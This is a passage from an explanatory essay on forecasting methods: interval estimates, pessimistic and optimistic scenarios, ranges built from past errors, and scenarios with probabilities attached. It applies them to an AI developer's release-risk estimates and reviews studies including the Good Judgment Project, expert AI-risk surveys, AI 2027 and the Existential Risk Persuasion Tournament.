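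That is a poor result for the scenarios if people read them as ranges, as many do, but it isn't necessarily a criticism of the agency. Such scenarios usually show what would follow from different assumptions, for example about oil prices, and don't come with probabilities. The highest and lowest aren't meant as the limits of what is likely.

### Asking for each end separately

The width of the range people give also depends on whether they are asked for it in one question or two. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for high and low estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew.

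They also compared two ways of asking for a range. Some people gave a single range with an 80% chance of containing the answer. Others gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, a number they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should produce the same range, but people were less overconfident when they gave each end separately. One possible reason is that each question makes people search their memory again, much as "considering the opposite" does. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) attributes this explanation to Soll and Klayman. In a similar comparison, reported in an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time. Ranges with separately chosen ends contained it 57% of the time, which was better but still not good.

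In a dissertation, Haran went further by dividing all the possible values into intervals and asking people for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The developer could ask its analyst for the chances that the model will harm 0 to 10 users, 11 to 50, 51 to 200, or more than 200. The ranges Haran derived from such answers contained the true value significantly more often than either ordinary 90% ranges or separately chosen 5th and 95th percentiles. The method also makes people consider the worst interval, because they have to give it a probability, even if it is zero.

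An easier check is to show people their own ranges. In 2005, Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants for ranges that they were, for instance, 90% sure contained an unknown number, such as the population of Spain. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that the same people later put the chance that their ranges were right much lower, for example at 50%. A day after an analyst writes 120 as her pessimistic case, someone could ask her how likely the model is to harm more than 120 users. If she says 25%, 120 was too low to be a one-in-ten value.

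### Pessimistic cases that people write and then ignore

Better questions help only if the pessimistic case affects the forecast that the developer uses, and it may not. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiment, students who described how their assignments could go badly still predicted much the same finishing time as everyone else. They said they would finish about 0.7 days after the deadline if everything went as in their worst-case story, but they expected to finish 1.4 days before it. None of the students in the experiment expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them did.

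The students' realistic scenarios were nearly as optimistic as their best-case ones. When students described how the assignment would actually go, they mentioned an average of 0.5 possible problems, compared with 0.1 in the best-case stories and 5.9 in the worst-case ones. An analyst's base case may similarly be close to an optimistic case.

In another experiment, students wrote both a best and a worst case. The best cases had them finishing about three days early and the worst cases about 0.4 days early. They actually finished about 0.7 days early, so the worst cases were, on average, close to an ordinary outcome. But the students' final predictions followed their best cases, whichever they had written first. The worst cases would have been more accurate forecasts than those predictions, although this was not true in the first experiment.

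To test whether people discounted their worst cases because they found them far-fetched, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to write likely or unlikely stories about filing their tax returns. Likely optimistic stories led to predictions of earlier filing than unlikely optimistic ones, but the likelihood of a pessimistic story made no difference. They concluded that people want to believe things will go well, and also think they can deal with obstacles. For example, a student whose computer fails can borrow a friend's. An engineer who writes a pessimistic case about a weak filter may likewise assume that her team would repair it in time, and leave her estimate unchanged.

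Outsiders who read such stories gave them too much weight. Those who read a pessimistic story predicted that its writer would file 6 days before the tax deadline, but the writers filed 13 days before it. Those who read an optimistic story predicted 20 days, but the writers filed 11 days before. The two errors roughly cancelled out across the group. If the developer gives its cases to outside reviewers, it should show every reviewer both the optimistic and pessimistic cases, or show each case to half the reviewers and average the answers.

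The participants were students working alone on tasks with deadlines, and the researchers caution that groups, or companies with a formal scenario process, may behave differently. A developer can reduce the risk by attaching a rule to the pessimistic case, such as not releasing a model if its one-in-ten case exceeds 100 harmed users. A forecast of 120 would then block the release, so the developer couldn't treat it like a forecast of 40.

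### When two cases make the forecast worse

Showing people both an optimistic and a pessimistic case can also do harm. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read short optimistic and pessimistic texts about each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other. A pessimistic text might describe a dispute with a supplier.

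The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast every time. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, those with mild scenarios by 24.3 and those with strong ones by 23.4. Standard forecasting software missed it by 10.7. The students who read scenarios also made worse decisions about how many units to produce, mainly because their forecasts were worse.

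Forecasters tend to read too much into the latest figure, and the scenarios made this worse. For the less noisy products, students without scenarios forecast about 1.1 units too many for each unit by which the last week's demand exceeded the product's average, and students with scenarios forecast about 1.5 too many. This is probably because students found the optimistic text convincing and the pessimistic one easy to dismiss after a good week, and the reverse after a bad week. A developer's staff may react the same way if they read their optimistic and pessimistic cases after a month without complaints.

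The scenarios didn't make the students less confident. Nearly everyone, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much demand varied. Yet the students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5. In a 1987 study that Goodwin and colleagues cite, Schnaars and Topol found that optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident but not more accurate.

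However, the design put scenarios at a disadvantage because demand was constant apart from noise. The texts therefore contained no information about the following week, and students would have done best to ignore them. In practice, a pessimistic case may contain useful information, such as news of a real supplier dispute. The experiment shows that people can't be relied on to discount an uninformative scenario, but it didn't test how much they would gain from an informative one.

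### Building ranges from past errors

A developer with a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes can calculate a pessimistic case instead of asking someone to imagine it. Suppose that in each of the twenty earlier releases the analyst's pessimistic case was three times her base case, as it is now. For each release, the developer calculates the ratio of users actually harmed to the base case, then sorts the ratios. Seven are above 3, so seven outcomes were worse than the pessimistic case. If the second-highest ratio is 8 and the third-highest is 6, a multiplier of 7 would have left two outcomes in twenty worse than the pessimistic case, as intended. With a base case of 40 users, the new pessimistic case is 280 instead of 120.

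Ranges of this kind have done well when researchers have checked how often they contain the outcome. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports a test on deaths in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Two kinds of 95% range based on past errors contained 91% and 86% of the outcomes over the whole year, so both were somewhat too narrow. A conventional statistical model did slightly better, at 93%. All three came much closer to their target than the finance executives did to theirs, but deaths in whole countries are much more regular than harm from a new kind of product.

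Past errors were a better guide to the width of a range than to its centre. Kaack and colleagues also shifted the energy agency's projections to correct for their average past error, which made the forecasts worse for most of the 18 quantities. The direction of the errors had changed, as it did with American forecasts of Soviet missiles, but their typical size was more stable. A developer whose base cases have been too low may therefore have better grounds for widening its next range than for raising its next base case.

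The method fails when the future differs in kind from the past record. The energy researchers had about 30 years of projections and still considered that a very small sample, especially since both the agency's models and the market had changed. Data from twenty chatbot releases would be little help in forecasting the risks of the first model that can make payments on its own.

For forecasters with no track record, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post, suggests stretching a range by a fixed factor and then claiming only a 50% chance that it contains the true value. In the post's example, a guess that the American footballer Tom Brady threw for between 20,000 and 100,000 yards in his career becomes 13,000 to 150,000. The method takes the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale and makes the distance to each end 1.5 times as long.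 It turns the analyst's range of 5 to 120 users into roughly 2 to 266. If the true number is equally likely to fall above or below that range, the model has a one-in-four chance of harming more than 266 people. The post offers this as a rule of thumb, and the right amount of stretching would vary between forecasters.

Widening every range by the same factor can correct coverage, but it can't show which release is the most uncertain. The stock analysts had some ability to judge which of their forecasts were more uncertain. A developer could therefore let its analyst decide which models get wider ranges than others, and use the record of past misses to set how wide the ranges are overall.

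## Scenarios with probabilities attached

A developer can check a pessimistic case of 120 harmed users against its record, but it can't learn from the number what would cause such a bad year or how to see it coming. A scenario can describe the causes and the warning signs, though scenario writers usually leave out the probabilities. In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

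A planner who follows their proposal first describes several futures that would call for different decisions. She then looks for nearer events that are more likely in some of those futures than in others, and turns them into questions with a date and a clear test. Forecasters give each event a probability and revise it as news comes in. A single question captures little of a scenario, so the planner uses clusters of questions. She gradually learns from the forecasts which future is approaching, and uses the forecasters' scores to judge how far to trust their next forecasts.

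### Adding up the risk

Suppose the developer writes three scenarios for the coming year, one each for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Rapid progress makes its new model riskier, perhaps because customers connect the model to more powerful tools. The analyst estimates the probability of each scenario, then the probability of a serious incident if that scenario happens, which is called a conditional forecast. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its conditional forecast and adding the results gives the overall probability of a serious incident.

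| AI progress | Probability | Incident risk in that scenario | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Rapid | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **6.0%** |

The rapid scenario has only a 20% chance but accounts for two thirds of the risk. Moving ten points of probability from rapid to slow would lower the total to 4.1%. Keeping the probabilities and halving the incident risk in the rapid scenario would lower it to 4%. Removing all the risk from the slow scenario would lower it only to 5.6%. The analyst should therefore spend most of her time on the rapid scenario, which is also the one she knows least about.

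A developer that refuses any risk above 5% would block the model if its estimated risk were 6% and release it if the estimate were 4.1%. Reasonable people can easily differ by ten percentage points in their estimates about the speed of AI progress, so a manager who wants the release could get it by arguing only about AI progress in general, without mentioning the model. Writing out the calculation doesn't prevent this, but it lets colleagues see which number the manager changed.

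The method also requires that exactly one of the scenarios must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts gave their futures for Canada probabilities that added up to 158%. If the analyst's probabilities for her three scenarios also added up to 158%, in the same proportions as before, she would estimate the total risk at 9.5% instead of 6%.

Changing the scenario probabilities moves the forecasts for all of the developer's releases, but by different amounts. Suppose the developer also plans to release a translation tool with incident risks of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios, for an overall risk of 2.8%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one lowers the tool's risk by 0.2 points and the new model's by 1.9. This difference improves discrimination only if the analyst is right about which product is more sensitive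 to rapid progress.

### Questions that separate the scenarios

The developer could now ask forecasters whether any AI agent will pass a particular test of unsupervised work by the end of March. Suppose the analyst thinks this has a 10% chance if progress is slow, 30% if it is moderate and 80% if it is rapid. Her overall forecast is then 32%. If an agent passes, the probability of the rapid scenario rises from 20% to 50%, and the total risk rises from 6% to 11.6%. If none passes, the probability of the rapid scenario falls to about 6% and the total risk to 3.4%. An event that was equally likely in all three scenarios would leave the total risk at 6%, whether or not it happened.

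This gives the developer a reason to release the model to a few customers first and decide about the rest in April. It also lets the analyst score her 32% within months. But that score is almost no evidence about the 20% incident risk in the rapid scenario, which contributes most to the total. If progress is slow, nobody will ever learn whether 20% was right, and if it is rapid, the developer will see only one outcome for this model. Ten releases in the same year would give it ten outcomes, but all from the same scenario.

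### A randomised trial of scenario training

The Good Judgment Project tested whether thinking in scenarios makes probabilities more accurate. It was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament paid for by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed, and 85 questions closed in time for scoring.

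Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Three groups took about 45 minutes of scenario training at the start of the year, three took probability training of the same length, and three took neither. Within each set of three, people in one group worked alone, people in another worked alone but saw the range of other people's forecasts, and people in the third discussed the questions in teams.

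The scenario module taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The probability module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, extend past trends, and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

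Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant. For questions that stayed open for at least a month, the researchers also compared Brier scores at three points while each question was open. The scores below use the 0-to-2 scale.

| Group and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
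|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
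| Teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week. In a simple average across the three kinds of group, it improved scores by 0.04 in the first week but by less than 0.01 in the later periods, and teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams in the last week. Probability training improved scores by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 later. This may be because scenarios help when people have little news to go on, and stop helping once events have ruled out most of the possible futures. People estimating risks before an AI system's release also have little news to go on, like forecasters in the first week. But these are small differences between group averages, and forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the pattern is weaker evidence than the overall result,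 which the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination, but those tests compared all three kinds of training at once, so they don't show that scenario training alone improved discrimination.

The trial also can't separate the effect of writing scenarios from that of the module's other advice. A person who learns to make her probabilities add up to 100% may improve without writing any scenarios. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to teach one group only to write scenarios and another only to keep its probabilities coherent. The untrained groups received no substitute lesson, so some of the benefit may have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about forecasting. Still, Tetlock's earlier exercises had made experts' probabilities incoherent, and this trial suggests that people can use scenarios without that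 harm if someone warns them about it.

### A second look at the trial

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the scenario module in more detail. The researchers asked forecasters to make their probabilities coherent, challenge their assumptions and identify the main causes. Forecasters then considered the best and worst cases and estimated a range with a 95% chance of containing the outcome. Finally, the researchers warned them not to overcorrect for their biases. The module was designed to resemble the training that intelligence analysts already received, so this is one of the few tests of such techniques against real outcomes.

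Their analysis of the first year included only people who had answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved the average Brier score by 11% and probability training by 10%, from 0.42 to about 0.38 in both cases. The difference between the two was not significant. Mellers and colleagues' finding that probability training was better therefore depends partly on which forecasters the analysis includes. Comparing the full sample is fairer because it keeps the groups as random assignment created them. Trained forecasters tended to answer fewer questions, and after the cut-off the analysis included 152 untrained people but only 113 with scenario training, who may have been unusually committed.

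Some of the benefit may also have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained forecasters made about 1.6 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained ones, and people who updated more often were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that both kinds of training still helped after controlling for the number and timing of forecasts.

The project merged the two modules in its second year, so later results can't isolate the effect of scenarios. Training improved scores by 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that cited comparisons with similar past events were significantly more accurate, but those that cited "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to imagining surprises, were not. Chang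 and colleagues don't conclude that the other principles were useless, because they designed all ten to work together and couldn't measure how much each one added to the rest. Forecasters may also have cited past events mainly on questions that had good comparisons, which were perhaps easier.

In the first year, trained forecasters did badly on the question of whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before 2012. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such clashes had happened, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored worse (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Those are roughly the scores for saying 15% and 19% throughout. The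 trained teams had probably reasoned well and been unlucky. A developer whose staff make careful forecasts of rare incidents should expect a few scores like this and shouldn't abandon the method after one.

### Scenarios for AI in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One set of questions describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. In results published in November 2025, the average expert expected 28% to choose the slow scenario and 23% to choose the rapid one.

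A panel vote is a practical way to settle which of the three broad scenarios came true, and it will let the institute score the forecasts. But the share of votes a forecaster expects a scenario to get isn't the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is sure that 2030 will fall halfway between moderate and rapid may expect the panel to split evenly. Another may think it equally likely that everyone will choose moderate or that everyone will choose rapid. Both would answer 50% for each scenario, although only the second is unsure which will come about. A developer that uses these shares in its risk calculation should first ask its own forecasters for probabilities.

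### Harm with and without mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the harm AI might cause between 2025 and 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they try to reduce the risks in practical and cost-effective ways. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the ones they knew about. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons.

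For each risk and scenario, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

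| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The study gives no probability for either scenario, so readers have to assume one to calculate a total risk. For dangerous capabilities, the assumption would make only a moderate difference: the total would be about 21% if mitigations had a 10% chance of happening and 13% if they had a 90% chance. Scenario probabilities mattered more in the developer's calculation because the incident risk was twenty times as high in the worst scenario as in the best.

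The difference between the two columns is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario descriptions short because figures such as a share of national income might have influenced the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured a few voluntary standards, and another strict licensing of the largest models. People could also disagree in 2030 about which scenario had happened, and then nobody could say which of the two forecasts to score.

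The categories of harm would cause problems too. "Severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. An expert could also judge a harm catastrophic because of a large financial loss, while a reader of the results thinks it means a million deaths. A developer writing its own scenarios could avoid this confusion by asking about one kind of harm at a time.

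It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 figures as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers did not ask for that probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. For example, a single cyberattack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, and competition between states.

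The experts specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasts, and those who agreed to take part may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers say that the estimates broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard a 2% risk agrees with a 20% risk. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for deciding whether any one risk is acceptable. For example, the experts thought mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance of catastrophe from concentration of power by only about two fifths.

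### Planning without agreeing on probabilities

In the RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend using forecasts to choose and structure scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. They suggest preparing for rapid AI progress as military planners prepare for a possible war, without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. It isn't a systematic review, and language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, with people checking the claims and references.

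The recommendation suits emergency planning better than the decision to release a model. A plan for withdrawing the model costs little and would be worth having whether the rapid scenario had a 5% or a 30% chance, so the developer can leave the probabilities vague when it prepares one. It has to state them when it decides on the release, because moving ten points of probability was enough to lower its estimate from 6% to 4.1%, which is under the developer's limit.

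Sarma and colleagues are also cautious because forecasters have no track record of predicting when AI will reach that level, which it hasn't yet done. Accuracy on short-term questions, such as whether a system will reach a certain test score by next year, may not carry over to long-term ones. They recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would at least produce some scores in the meantime. They also want decision makers to choose triggers in advance. For example, planners would reconsider any assumption of slow progress if there were evidence that AI systems were doing more than half of AI research. This is close to Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal, but it adds a planned response to each question.

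Scenarios also need to state what kind of progress they mean. The review distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it has large effects on society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Wording makes a large difference even within one survey. In 2023, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If the developer's "rapid progress" scenario could mean either better models in laboratories or faster adoption by customers, two analysts may give it different probabilities without disagreeing. The two meanings also imply different incident risks, since a model that few people use has fewer chances to cause harm.

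### Asking what would happen if someone acted

According to Sarma and colleagues, decision makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether they could change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different policies. The answers would be more useful than a single forecast for choosing a policy, but correct answers can still mislead people about what a policy would do.

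Suppose AI progress has a 20% chance of being rapid. Without new rules, the chance of a serious incident is 20% if progress is rapid and 3% if it isn't, and new rules would halve both. Governments tend to act when alarmed, so the chance that they adopt the rules is 80% if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. A forecaster who knew all this would put the risk at 5.8% if governments adopt the rules and 4% if they don't. The rules seem to increase the danger, even though they halve it in both cases, because governments are more likely to adopt them when the danger is high.

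Forecasters can avoid this by giving separate answers for rapid and slower progress, which would show the benefit of the rules in each case. They could instead estimate the risk if governments adopted the rules for an unrelated reason, such as a change of leadership. The same problem arises inside a company. If a developer adds a second filter only to its riskiest models, its past releases may make it look as if second filters cause incidents.

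### Grading a single detailed scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows AI companies month by month as their systems take over more and more AI research, until progress becomes extremely fast. It tells a single story until near the end, when it splits into two versions, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. They drew on existing trends and tabletop exercises in which people acted out the decisions of companies and governments. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the view that expanding current methods will soon produce human-level AI.

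A scenario with this many details is almost certain to get at least one wrong, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it for a single error or to treat it as a forecast of exactly what will happen. Readers need some measure of how close it came to what actually happened.

In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by speed. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. If the scenario has a system reaching a certain test result after 8 months and a real system reaches it after 12, the pace is 8 divided by 12, or about 67%. At a steady 65%, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen a little over three years after it.

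Reporting that events moved at 65% of the predicted pace is more informative than calling the scenario "broadly right", and anyone can repeat the calculation later. But the pace may not stay steady. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Sarma and colleagues describe serious disagreement about whether that will lead to sudden gains, gradual ones, or delays from shortages of data and hardware. All three are compatible with a pace of 65% in the first year. An average can also hide important differences. If investment ran at 110% of the predicted pace and capabilities at 20%, the average would be 65%, but the world would look very different than if both had run at 65%.

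The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and someone else might have chosen different measures or weighted them differently. A fairer test would compare the scenario with a simple extension of the trends visible in April 2025. If that extension was closer to the year's actual progress, the detailed story made the forecast worse, although it might still have helped readers think through what such a future would involve.

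A pace score can't measure calibration, because *AI 2027* gives a date for each event without a probability. Kokotajlo has separately estimated when human-level AI will arrive, and according to Sarma and colleagues, by late 2025 he had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. A developer that used *AI 2027* as its rapid scenario would still have to decide how likely it was. If the next such scenario had fifty dated milestones, each published with a probability, readers could check its calibration as well as its pace.

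## What happened when optimists and pessimists forecast AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, has twice asked people who disagree about the dangers of AI to argue with each other and give probabilities. Nobody was assigned a side, so the two studies test how sincere pessimists and optimists affect each other's forecasts, as in the experiments on authentic dissent. The studies can't show what effect an assigned devil's advocate would have had. They also concern disasters that could kill much of humanity, which are far rarer than the serious incidents a developer would forecast for the first year.

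### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a tournament from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts on these subjects. The rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions about the next two years or less. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

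It had four stages. First, everyone gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to reconsider. Third, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own one last time. At every stage, people also explained their forecasts in writing.

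In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described how it rewarded participants. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030.

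The table shows the final median forecasts of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The figures come from an account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
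| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh the dangers of new technology, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

### How far the two sides moved

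In the first stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. If a government tolerated no risk above 5%, the experts' change would have mattered because it moved their median from above the limit to below it. But if someone calculated expected harm by multiplying the probability by the harm of extinction, the result would still be about eight times as high with the experts' median as with the superforecasters'.

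Even that change may not have come from persuasion. Karger thinks news about growing interest in AI safety could have reassured the experts during the tournament. Many experts also dropped out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, the experts' median forecast would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger suspects the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, but he calls the dropouts a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

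The experts were volunteers, and about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI, so the experts' estimates might be higher than those of their profession as a whole. But the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, which would have lowered the group's estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

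Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The forecasters most worried about AI gave especially extreme estimates for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. These forecasters also overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future.

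Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format as well. They argued through written comments on a website, often with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that replies usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger read many of the exchanges. In some, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk, a superforecaster answered that these were only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed her forecast.

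Disagreement helped the groups in the hidden-profile experiments because each member knew something the others didn't. The main arguments about AI and extinction are public, and many of the experts and superforecasters had probably already heard them. A developer's staff may have more to learn from each other, since one of them might know about a failed test that the rest haven't heard of.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

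A bonus for accuracy paid in 2100 gives little incentive to forecasters who will be dead by then. For distant questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say. Each person gave their own probability of, for example, extinction by 2100, and then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts. They were scored on how close those predictions were and earned nothing for their own probabilities, which are the figures the institute mostly reports.

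The method relies on the other group being well informed and trying to be accurate. If so, someone predicting its answers without seeing them should do best by working out the right answer herself. Karger accepts that the choice of group matters. People asked to predict what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated question might just answer 50%.

He and his colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid according to how accurate they were, and a third were paid for predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). Both paid groups made more accurate forecasts than the first group. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for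 accuracy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two paid groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

The same review describes reciprocal scoring as a group version of "output agreement", a scheme that pays people when their answers match. The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement even when the shared answer is wrong. Suppose the developer's analyst thinks a release has a 30% chance of causing an incident and expects her colleagues' median to be 10%. She will score best by predicting 10%, even if she is the only one who has noticed the weakness in the filter. If everyone reasons this way, the developer pays its staff to repeat a shared mistake. Asking separately for the analyst's own forecast, as the tournament did, at least records the 30%.

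The experiment with the public doesn't fully answer the objection, because its participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters who had no reason to predict theirs. In the tournament, superforecasters also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters, so they could score well by relying on a belief they all shared, whether or not it was true.

Forecasters with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other forecasters' answers more accurately, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best-scoring fifth of experts it was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. If skill at predicting other forecasters goes with skill at predicting the future, the risk is probably lower than most of the experts thought. But it is hard to know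 what to conclude from the scores. Hadshar notes that superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting the experts' answers. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

Critics could say that the tournament's participants had too many subjects to cover and too little time for AI. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute describes it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

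The researchers chose people with opposing views. The "sceptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The "concerned" group consisted of eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

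Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, held video calls and discussed the subject online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

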